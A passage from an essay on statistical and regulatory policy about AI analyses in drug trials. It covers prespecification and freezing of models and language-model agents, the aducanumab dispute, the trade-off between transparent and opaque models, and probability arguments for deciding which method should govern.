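European regulators take a position close to this one. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) treats an AI model that transforms, analyses or interprets trial data as part of the statistical analysis. For late-stage trials, the statistical analysis plan must describe the data processing in detail and include a frozen, documented set of models, unless the agency has already qualified them for that use. In pivotal trials, which provide the main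 evidence for an approval application, the agency does not accept models that keep updating as data arrive (incremental learning). A sponsor that wants to modify the model during the trial must consult the regulator and amend the plan.

The sponsor must freeze the models and the data processing before it locks and unblinds the database. If anyone makes an unplanned change to either after that, the agency regards the results as post hoc and "not suited for confirmatory evidence generation". It also encourages sponsors to publish their models before using them in a pivotal trial, so that outsiders can review them. The rules are looser after approval, and models that sort reports of side effects may keep learning. Naming an opaque model in advance is not enough in Europe, because the agency prefers transparent models and wants prospective testing of any model that bears on the primary endpoint.

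### Freezing a language model agent

A language model agent has more parts to freeze than a simple neural network, and a change in any of them can change the estimate.

The plan needs a dated model version, because a provider can replace the model behind a product name. Huang and colleagues specified a snapshot from 11 December 2025. The plan also needs the full text of the instructions, since a few words changed how Allen and Peterson's models behaved. It needs to cover the agent's tools, including the software libraries, their versions, and whether the agent can search the web, where it might find other people's results. It also needs the settings that users rarely look at, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the limits on each run. Bertran and colleagues set the temperature to a value meant to encourage variety and stopped each run after 250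 messages or an hour.

A plan should also define a failed run and specify what happens after one. Bertran's auditor excluded a third of all runs. If a sponsor may read the results before deciding which runs failed, it regains the freedom to choose that the plan was supposed to remove.

Specifying the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, does not guarantee that an agent run on a provider's servers will produce the same text twice. Tiny numerical differences between machines can change one word, and every later word depends on it. A sponsor could instead specify a number of runs and a rule for combining them, such as taking the median of 101 estimates. The plan would need a separate method for the confidence interval, because the spread between runs measures the agent's inconsistency, not the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients.

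Continued access is harder to guarantee. A provider may retire a model while a drug is still under review, and then nobody can rerun the analysis. If the model's parameters are published, the regulator can avoid this by keeping its own copy. Otherwise, the sponsor would need an agreement that the provider will keep the model available for as long as the regulator might have questions.

A sponsor can avoid most of these difficulties by having the agent write the analysis code before unblinding and then freezing the code. Huang's agents worked in a similar way to keep the data confidential. They wrote programs from a description of the data, and the researchers ran the programs locally. A statistician can read such a program, and the model that wrote it no longer matters unless the program calls an opaque model. The agent can no longer react to surprises in the unblinded results, but proponents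 of this view intend that restriction.

### Aducanumab

The best-known recent dispute over a planned and an unplanned analysis did not involve AI. It concerned aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its manufacturer, Biogen, tested it in two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which had the same design and about 1,640 patients each. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The primary outcome was the change over 78 weeks in a dementia score that runs from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning worse impairment.

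The plan included a futility analysis, an interim check used to stop trials that are unlikely to succeed. Once enough time had passed for about half the patients to finish, statisticians calculated the chance that each trial would end with a significant benefit. The plan defined the trials as futile if that chance was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The calculation pooled data from the two trials to predict the remaining results, which assumed that the drug was working about equally well in each. The results met the criteria, and Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019.

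The assumption was wrong. At the interim check, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than patients on placebo in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. When the investigators redid the calculation without pooling, the high dose had a 59% chance of success in EMERGE and a 0% chance in ENGAGE, and the trials would not have met the futility criteria. More data had also come in before the announcement. In the final analysis, the high dose slowed decline by 0.39 points in EMERGE (95% interval 0.09 to 0.69, p = 0.012), or 22%. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo (p = 0.833).

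These figures came from the planned primary analysis, except that the investigators left out data collected after the announcement. The unplanned step was to base the case for approval on EMERGE and discount ENGAGE. Biogen attributed the difference between the trials to the dose. Partway through, it had raised the target dose for carriers of a risk gene, and the change reached more patients in EMERGE. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes a post hoc analysis in which the ENGAGE patients who received the most drug responded much like those in EMERGE. Emerson objects to this analysis because patients who complete a full course of a drug may differ from other patients in ways that randomisation no longer balances. He also points out that in ENGAGE the high dose did worse than the low one.

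Selecting the better of two trials raises the chance of a false positive, just as selecting among analyses does. If a drug is useless, the better of two independent trials will reach p = 0.012 or less with probability 1 − 0.988², or 2.4%, which is twice the reported figure. Simply pooling the two published estimates gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with an interval from 0.39 points of benefit to 0.03 of harm, which is compatible with either a small real effect or none.

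FDA's reviewers disagreed. The clinical review found EMERGE convincing. The statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another study, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. In November 2020, FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could reasonably serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness. Ten voted no and one was uncertain, according to *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021), a memo from the agency's neuroscience director to the panel's chair.

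Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*, argue that Massie's statistical review was wrong on several points, including its reading of the analysis plan. The review held that none of EMERGE's secondary outcomes could count as significant, because the low dose had failed on the primary outcome and that ended the testing sequence. Dickson and colleagues reply that the protocol let testing of the high dose continue, and the trial report describes the procedure the same way. Emerson sides with the review and says that the analysis plan, once Biogen posted it, confirmed the review's reading. A plan can settle a dispute only if both sides read it the same way, and this one should have been public and unambiguous from the start.

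Dickson and colleagues also combined four outcomes from both trials and found 20% less decline (p = 0.0003). They chose the combination after the results were known, and they assumed a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes, although they cite about 0.5 from earlier trials. The higher figure would weaken the result. Even so, they do not accept the clinical review's claim that ENGAGE did not weaken the evidence from EMERGE, and they say much of the difference between the trials remains unexplained.

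FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 on a different basis, accelerated approval. This route allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if its effect on a surrogate, a measure that stands in for how patients fare, is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The surrogate was amyloid. The advisers had not directly discussed this route, and the head of FDA's biostatistics office opposed it at a meeting in April, as Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports. In the trial report, all the analyses of biological markers, including amyloid, are exploratory. Amyloid fell substantially in both trials, but patients on the high dose declined more slowly only in EMERGE.

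According to Emerson, the European Medicines Agency recommended against approval in December 2021, and in April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, decided to pay for the drug only within randomised trials. Biogen withdrew it in January 2024, according to AJMC (2025), a journal on managed care. A year later, the inspector general of the US health department raised concerns about 3 of the 24 accelerated approvals it had reviewed (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025). Pharmacy Times' *FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Under Scrutiny for Key Drug Approvals* (2025) names aducanumab as one of the three and lists reliance on unplanned analyses among the concerns.

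None of this proves that aducanumab does not work. The case shows the danger of choosing the favourable half of the evidence, but it also poses a problem for people who defend following the plan, because the trouble began when everyone followed a planned rule that rested on a false assumption.

### When the plan is wrong

The main objection to letting the planned analysis govern is that investigators write plans before they know what the data will look like, and they can choose a poor method or a bad assumption. A strict rule would then force the regulator to act on an answer that everyone involved believes is mistaken. Defenders of the rule have several replies, but each covers only some cases.

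One reply is to run sensitivity analyses. The EMERGE investigators used them to test different assumptions about missing data, and the benefit remained, but the analyses could not explain why ENGAGE had a different result. When a sensitivity analysis does undermine the primary result, ICH guidance does not say which analysis should replace the primary one.

Investigators can amend a plan while the trial is still blinded. Emerson thinks Biogen should have done so in 2017, when it raised the dose. If the drug worked and higher doses worked better, later patients would respond better than earlier ones, and the interim data would no longer predict the later results. Biogen could have worked this out without seeing any results, and Emerson would have dropped the futility analysis. Amendment suits AI because models improve quickly and a long trial may outlast several generations of them. A sponsor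 that finds a better model in the third year can adopt it, with the regulator's agreement, as long as the outcomes stay hidden. But some faults show up only when someone compares treated patients with the control group, and by then the trial is no longer blinded, so it is too late to amend the plan this way.

Sponsors that cannot choose between two methods can name both and divide the permitted error between them. If WAYFIND's plan had given the pathologists' reading and the software's reading a threshold of 2.5% each, the software's p-value of 0.0011 would have counted as a planned success on that measure. Dividing the error makes the test stricter for each method, and the regulator would still have to accept the software's reading as a measure of the disease.

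The most complete reply is to run a new trial in which the unplanned analysis becomes the planned one. Emerson's calculations suggest that this need not mean finding fewer effective drugs. Suppose a million patients are available for trials and one candidate drug in ten works. If sponsors run only large trials of 500 patients each, 160 effective drugs and 45 ineffective ones succeed. If they use 70% of the patients in small screening trials and the rest in trials to confirm the promising results, 162 effective drugs and 4 ineffective ones succeed. An exploratory AI analysis could serve as the screening trial, but the comparison would hold only if its error rate were known. For aducanumab, Emerson proposed giving every participant the drug and then randomly withdrawing it from some of those who tolerated it and seemed to respond, which would ease concern about assigning people to placebo from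 the start.

But a new trial takes years that patients with a progressive disease do not have, and a very rare disease may never have enough patients for a second trial. The plan's defenders can answer that a regulator may still allow access on weak evidence if it says the evidence is weak and requires confirmation. Accelerated approval is meant to work this way, but Emerson notes that the FDA gave Biogen nine years to produce confirmatory results for aducanumab, and the drug was off the market in under three.

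Opaque methods make the objection harder to answer. When a planned regression rests on a bad assumption, reviewers can often spot it in the plan in time for a blinded amendment. A frozen neural network may have an equally serious fault that nobody can find by reading the plan or diagnose when the results look odd. Prespecification stops people from choosing a convenient answer, but the regulator must then depend on whatever analysis they chose beforehand.

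## The view that the transparent method should govern unless shown inadequate

Some people would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to base a decision on an opaque analysis, requiring them to show that transparent ones fall short. If that evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the decision should follow the transparent analysis. They want this rule because a method named in advance can still be a bad one, and if it is a frozen neural network, reviewers may find no fault in it simply because they cannot follow it.

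In the blood-pressure trial, the sponsor would have to show that the regression, and any other transparent method that could replace it, is inadequate. It would not be enough that the network-adjusted estimate is significant and the regression's is not. The best time to make this case is while the sponsor and the regulator are agreeing on the plan. If the regulator accepts the case then, the network can be the primary analysis, and no transparent analysis added later can displace it.

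The European Medicines Agency takes this position in the same 2024 reflection paper that requires frozen models. It prefers transparent models because they strengthen procedural fairness and accountability and help prevent bias. It acknowledges that several of the best-performing kinds of model offer little insight into how they work, and it may accept a black box if "developers substantiate that transparent (i.e., interpretable) models show unsatisfactory performance or robustness". The developer must also supply a general rationale, the model's architecture, its tuning and test results, and a plan for managing the risks of opacity.

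Read literally, the agency's condition depends only on how well the transparent model performs. If that model is satisfactory, a black box that does slightly better does not qualify. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) proposes a condition that is easier for a black box to meet. It would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, so a black box with any real advantage in accuracy would be allowed. Rudin's rule would be mandatory, however, while the agency states only a preference and does not define "unsatisfactory".

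### What a developer would have to show

Neither source describes the comparison step by step, but their requirements suggest how it would go. The developer would first state what the model must do and how well. The agency favours performance thresholds that developers define in advance and relate to the model's use. The developer would then seriously try to build a transparent model, using the same data and as much tuning as the black box gets. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep neural network from 2018.

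Next, the developer tests both models on data that neither has seen. The agency allows one final evaluation per test set, so a developer who revises the model after a poor result needs new, independent data for the next test. The developer should report results for small groups of patients and for different periods, because a good average can hide a failure in either. Finally, the developer has to show that the performance gap between the models is larger than chance would produce and large enough to affect decisions.

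*Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) reports that neural networks accounted for 62% to 65% of the variation in children's medical visits for asthma attacks in coastal Virginia. A generalized linear model, a close relative of ordinary regression, used the same predictors but accounted for 58% less, or roughly 26% of the variation, and its average error was 44% larger. This serious shortfall counts against only one transparent model. A basic model of this kind gives each predictor a straight-line effect, so a developer would still have to try transparent models that allow curves and interactions before concluding that transparent methods are inadequate. The researchers regard the network as a guide to building simpler models.

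A single comparison on fixed data can also understate how well a transparent method can perform. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models at the end were simple ones.

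Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A regulator could then judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies the opacity. Under either proposal, the developer has to show both that transparent models fail and that the black box works, because the first does not imply the second.

### Finding errors in the pneumonia models

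The most common argument for transparency is that people can find and trace a transparent model's errors. The standard example comes from a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

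Another method in the project produced explicit rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their risk low.

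An accuracy test on the same records would not have revealed this error. Suppose that 15% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home and that intensive care cuts this to 6% (the figures are invented). The records contain only the 6%. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. Asthmatic patients in both groups had received the same aggressive care, so a model that predicts 6% does better on the test than a corrected model that predicts 15%. Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would not expose the error either, as long as doctors kept sending asthmatics to intensive care. The error would appear only after someone had used the model to send patients home.

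The models estimated the risk of death under usual care, but the hospitals needed to know the risk of death at home. A careful statistician could have objected to this mismatch without reading any of the models. But the transparent rule showed which patients were in danger, which the objection alone would not have done.

The team knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, for example by removing that feature and retraining them, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but had a visible weight for asthma that anyone could change.

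Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried a more flexible transparent model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions (GA2M). It calculates a patient's risk score, the logarithm of the odds of death, as a sum:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a small map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 46 features and 10 pairs, so a doctor could inspect all of it in 56 graphs. The table gives AUCs for this model and others on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. GAM is the same model without the pairs.

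| Model | Type | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Transparent | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Transparent | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Transparent | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | Opaque | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | Opaque | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M was at least as accurate as the opaque models on pneumonia and about as accurate as the best of them on readmission. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They also revealed a quirk in the records, where heart rate was zero for 91% of patients because staff had entered zero when they did not measure it or assumed it was normal.

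Correcting such a model takes judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes deleting the asthma effect. The model then gives asthmatic patients an average risk, although their true risk without special care may be higher. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a feature for the care patients received and retraining, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. In a drug trial, analysts would have to make any such edit before unblinding.

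The pneumonia case is weaker evidence for transparency than people often assume. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the transparent rules from the 1990s exposed one dangerous pattern but missed others, involving chest pain and heart disease, which the researchers recognised only when they saw the later model. The error also arose because doctors chose treatments based on patients' histories, which randomisation prevents for the drug under test.

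Opaque software that measures outcomes can still make a similar mistake. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. In WAYFIND, the liver trial, software might likewise respond to something on the slides other than scarring. If the drugs changed that feature, the result would look like a benefit. But researchers did discover the X-ray fault, so opacity makes such errors harder, though not impossible, to find.

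### Contesting a decision

People can challenge a decision more effectively if they can see how it was made. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all forms will have at least one. If the errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. A defendant who doesn't know how the inputs affect the score can't tell whether a typing error changed it.

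Rudin's alternative is a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, and a defendant could check its result in seconds. But COMPAS is secret rather than opaque in the way a neural network is, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison is therefore a better argument for disclosure than for avoiding neural networks.

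Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a legal right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

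The right in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect before 2 December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and a law amending the Act in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that those rules now start in December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 keeps the general date because the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, postpones parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

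Article 86 is also weaker than a preference for transparent models. It lets organisations use a black box if they can explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Rudin made the same complaint about earlier European data protection law, which did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Drug approval is not among the areas the Future of Privacy Forum lists. A company or patient group contesting an AI analysis of a trial would therefore probably have to rely on other law.

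### Answering for a decision

Accountability can mean accepting responsibility for a decision or being able to give reasons for it, and only the second requires much transparency. The European Medicines Agency makes the sponsor responsible for ensuring that every algorithm is fit for purpose, whether or not anyone can understand it. But a regulator that refuses a drug because of a neural network's estimate can describe only the data and the network's performance in tests, not why the estimate was low.

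Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that users' character and training can make up for some of this. Writing mainly about the military, they think that people with well-developed judgement and a minimum of knowledge about an opaque system can use it responsibly. They do not think that requiring a human's approval is enough, because that person may lack the understanding, time or attention to intervene.

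In one example, security software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviewer can watch the video, see no weapon and correct the error, because the video provides an independent check. A drug regulator cannot check a network's estimate of a drug's benefit by observing the true benefit. The regulator can only compare the estimate with other evidence, such as a transparent analysis of the same trial, so even a regulator with good judgement still needs such an analysis.

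### Whether people use transparent models better

A less accurate model may do more good if people use it better. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) makes this argument against critics who call a general preference for simpler models in medicine a "lethal prejudice". A diagnostic model helps patients only through what doctors do with it, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. They are more likely to do so if the algorithm seems opaque.

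Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases on their own, an opaque model in 92% and a transparent one in 88%. Suppose also that doctors follow the opaque model half the time and the transparent one 90% of the time, whether or not the model is right. They will be right in 86% of cases with the opaque model and 87.2% with the transparent one. These figures are invented, and the transparent model leads to better decisions here only because doctors are assumed to follow it more often.

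Experiments with members of the public did not support that assumption. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants saw either the model's formula or a black box, and the model used either two features or eight. All of them saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

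In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

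The other two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the unusual apartments. Participants who had to make their own estimates before seeing the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the difference between the formula and the black box almost disappeared.

This is good evidence against assuming that transparency helps people use a model. It is weaker evidence about auditing, because nobody asked the participants to look for faults in the formula. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, were specialists examining a whole model before anyone used it. Drawing on the experiments, a regulator could ask reviewers to write down the effect they expect each variable to have before they see the fitted model, and could point out unusual patients to them.

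### Who gains from opacity

Because opacity benefits them, developers may claim that a model has to be opaque. The developer of COMPAS earns money by licensing it, and Rudin sees no clear way to profit from three published rules that work equally well. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) more generally regard organisations that make important decisions with algorithms as, to varying degrees, agents of the public. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent, who is supposed to serve someone else's interests, has different interests and can act on them unobserved. These organisations choose the algorithm and so control how opaque it is, and opacity can hide bias or careless work. A more explainable model often performs only slightly worse, so the public should not take claims that opacity is technically necessary at face value.

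A drug sponsor has a similar conflict of interest. It gains from approval and chooses its own analysis, and a regulator can't easily tell whether it seriously tried a transparent one. But a motive to exaggerate does not make the claim false, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that trade-offs between performance and explainability are well documented. Their argument justifies putting the burden of proof on the developer, who has the data and can run the comparison, but it is not a reason to reject a comparison the developer ran properly. The motive is also weaker in drug regulation than in the market for court software, because a sponsor that chooses an opaque model in Europe must do extra testing and documentation.

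Cofone and Strandburg would use error rates to decide when to demand more information, since publishing them does not reveal trade secrets. If errors fell much more heavily on some groups, or mostly in one direction, the law would presume that the organisation had to disclose more, which it could try to rebut. They add that even when a model is inscrutable, the organisation can usually disclose the training data's characteristics and what the designers built the system to achieve.

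### Explanations added afterwards

Some developers hope to keep an opaque model's accuracy by adding a separate explanation. The European Medicines Agency recommends adding one whenever possible and names two methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from each input, while LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single prediction. For images, the agency suggests saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most influenced the output.

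Rudin argues that explanations of black-box models must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions can misdescribe how the model makes them. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation can use race to reproduce a score that doesn't depend on it. Saliency maps can fail to distinguish one label from another. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it showed a flute.

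Hatherley and colleagues add that an explanation of how a model reached its output is different from a reason to believe the output. If software rates a patient as high-risk and highlights part of a breast scan, a doctor who disagrees learns little from the highlighting about whether the rating is correct.

Explanations added to a black box can still expose its errors. Anyone could have found the asthma pattern in the 1990s neural networks, without examining their inner workings, by comparing their predictions for two imaginary patients who differed only in having asthma. But someone would first have had to suspect a problem with asthma, or test every feature and combination of features, and finding no error would not show that the network was free of other faults. The agency's rule is therefore weakest where it relies on these methods to make a black box acceptable.

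### When the transparent model is wrong

A transparent model can also be wrong, and its errors harm people. On the pneumonia dataset where the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, logistic regression would misrank 23 of every 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, while the neural network would misrank 14. The team accepted the additional errors to avoid hidden ones whose number it could not estimate. The later GA2M does not show that this tradeoff was unnecessary, because Caruana and colleagues tested it on the project's other dataset, where the neural network's AUC had been only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

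Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. But this experience comes largely from data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains on images and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but maintains that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

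Reading biopsies in WAYFIND is an image task, and the existing alternative to the software is a pathologist. A pathologist can point to features on a slide but can't list every step from the slide to the score, which is one reason some people think critics hold AI to a double standard. If neither method is fully transparent, a rule that favours the transparent one gives little guidance.

A regulator could also set the burden of proof too high. Hatherley and colleagues quote a later article in which Rudin and a co-author suggest that it may always be possible to construct an interpretable model. If a developer had to prove otherwise, no opaque method could qualify, however large its advantage. A workable rule would require a fair comparison with the best transparent methods available when the sponsor writes the plan. The regulator would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for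 transparency, and neither Rudin nor the European Medicines Agency offers a figure.

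## The view that the more accurate method should govern

Some people would give up no accuracy for transparency. They argue that choosing the less accurate of two methods means accepting harm that the other would have prevented. Suppose an opaque test is right about 95% of patients and a transparent one about 85%. For every 10,000 patients, a hospital that chooses the transparent test misdiagnoses about 1,000 more people in return for being able to follow how the test reaches its results.

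People who hold this view can still value explanations. But they think that if transparency leads to fewer errors, tests will show it, and that a persuasive explanation of how a method works is a poor substitute for testing it.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The ethicist Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. London accepts that it is reasonable to expect explanations from structural engineers, who know most of the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand. Doctors know much less about the causes they work with. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

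Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. Investigators in another study gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people in that group than in the control group were getting cancer and dying.

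London concludes that careful testing deserves more trust than theory where knowledge of causes is patchy. London calls it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer a simpler, less accurate model when nobody can show that other benefits to patients offset the lost accuracy. London still wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which someone has tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Before doctors use a system, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and audits should continue afterwards.

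London also blames the danger in the pneumonia case on the plan to use a model for a task nobody had tested it on, not on opacity. But London's remedy works only if someone notices that the tested task and the intended one differ, and in the 1990s the team noticed because of a readable rule.

The comparison with drugs supports some uses of opaque AI better than others. Doctors know that lithium works, though they can't explain how, because investigators compared groups of patients using methods that anyone could check. Researchers can use the same kind of comparison to test an opaque program that reads scans. But an opaque analysis of a drug trial would replace the checkable comparison, and its result couldn't be checked against the drug's true effect, which nobody ever observes.

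### Human judgement as the alternative

People already make many of the decisions that AI might take over, and their reasoning is opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decision-making has serious transparency problems. They suspect that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard. A doctor can nearly always give reasons for a diagnosis, but may have thought of them after reaching it.

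Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* restates the argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders. The second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, since two equally opaque deciders might both need to improve. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* argues that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. One reason for a higher standard is scale, since a fault in popular software affects every hospital that uses it, while a radiologist's blind spot affects that radiologist's patients.

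Whether the double standard argument applies in drug regulation depends on what the AI would replace. It applies to the pathologists' readings in WAYFIND, but the opacity of human minds is irrelevant when a neural network would replace a planned regression.

Older research compared human judgement with simple formulas. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that had used both to predict the same outcomes, and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies. Formulas and other fixed rules were clearly better in 63, clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the fixed rules were about 10% more accurate.

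That average does not hold for every task. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease rarely outperformed doctors' judgement. The method that missed fewer cases generally also raised more false alarms.

These studies support choosing a method by its results rather than by how convincing an expert sounds. They provide weaker support for using black boxes, because most of the formulas that outperformed clinicians were short sums that a clerk could calculate, and the clinicians' judgment was the opaque method.

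### Which method is probably right in a dispute

A method's overall accuracy is not the chance that it is right when another method disagrees, because most cases are undisputed. For a yes-or-no question, let a be the probability that the opaque method is right and t the probability that the transparent one is. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the opaque method alone is right with probability a(1−t), and the transparent method alone with probability t(1−a). The chance that the opaque method is right, given a disagreement, is therefore:

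P = a(1−t) / [a(1−t) + t(1−a)]

With a = 0.95 and t = 0.85, only the opaque method is right in 14.25% of cases, and only the transparent method is right in 4.25%. They disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the opaque method is right in 77% of those (P = 77%). If the two methods are equally accurate, P is 50% and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

Being probably right is not always enough to justify an override. Suppose wrongly following the opaque method does k times as much harm as wrongly following the transparent one, and P is the probability that the opaque method is right when the two disagree. The expected harm is k(1−P) from following the opaque method and P from following the transparent one, so the opaque method should override only if P is greater than k/(k+1). If k is 4, the threshold is 80%, so a P of 77% falls short, and the opaque method would need an overall accuracy of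 about 95.8% to reach the threshold. If wrongly following the transparent method were instead four times as harmful, as it might be for a fatal disease with no other treatment, the threshold would be 20%.

A regulator also knows which method favours the drug, and this can greatly change how likely the opaque method is to be right. Emerson supposes that one candidate drug in ten works. If each method is also equally accurate for effective and ineffective drugs, then among 10,000 candidates the opaque method would endorse about 143 effective drugs and 383 ineffective ones that the transparent method would reject. The opaque method would therefore be right in only 27% of the disputes in which it favours approval, but in 97% of those in which it opposes approval. If half the candidates worked, as may be closer to the truth in late trials, the figure would be 77% in both directions. So when most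 candidates fail, the case for following a more accurate opaque method is much stronger when it opposes approval than when it favours approval.

Two methods that use the same data will often fail on the same cases, so their errors won't be independent. If each method's overall accuracy stays the same, each additional shared error leaves one fewer case that only the opaque method gets wrong and one fewer that only the transparent method gets wrong. Because the opaque method makes fewer errors overall, it is right in a larger share of the disagreements that remain.

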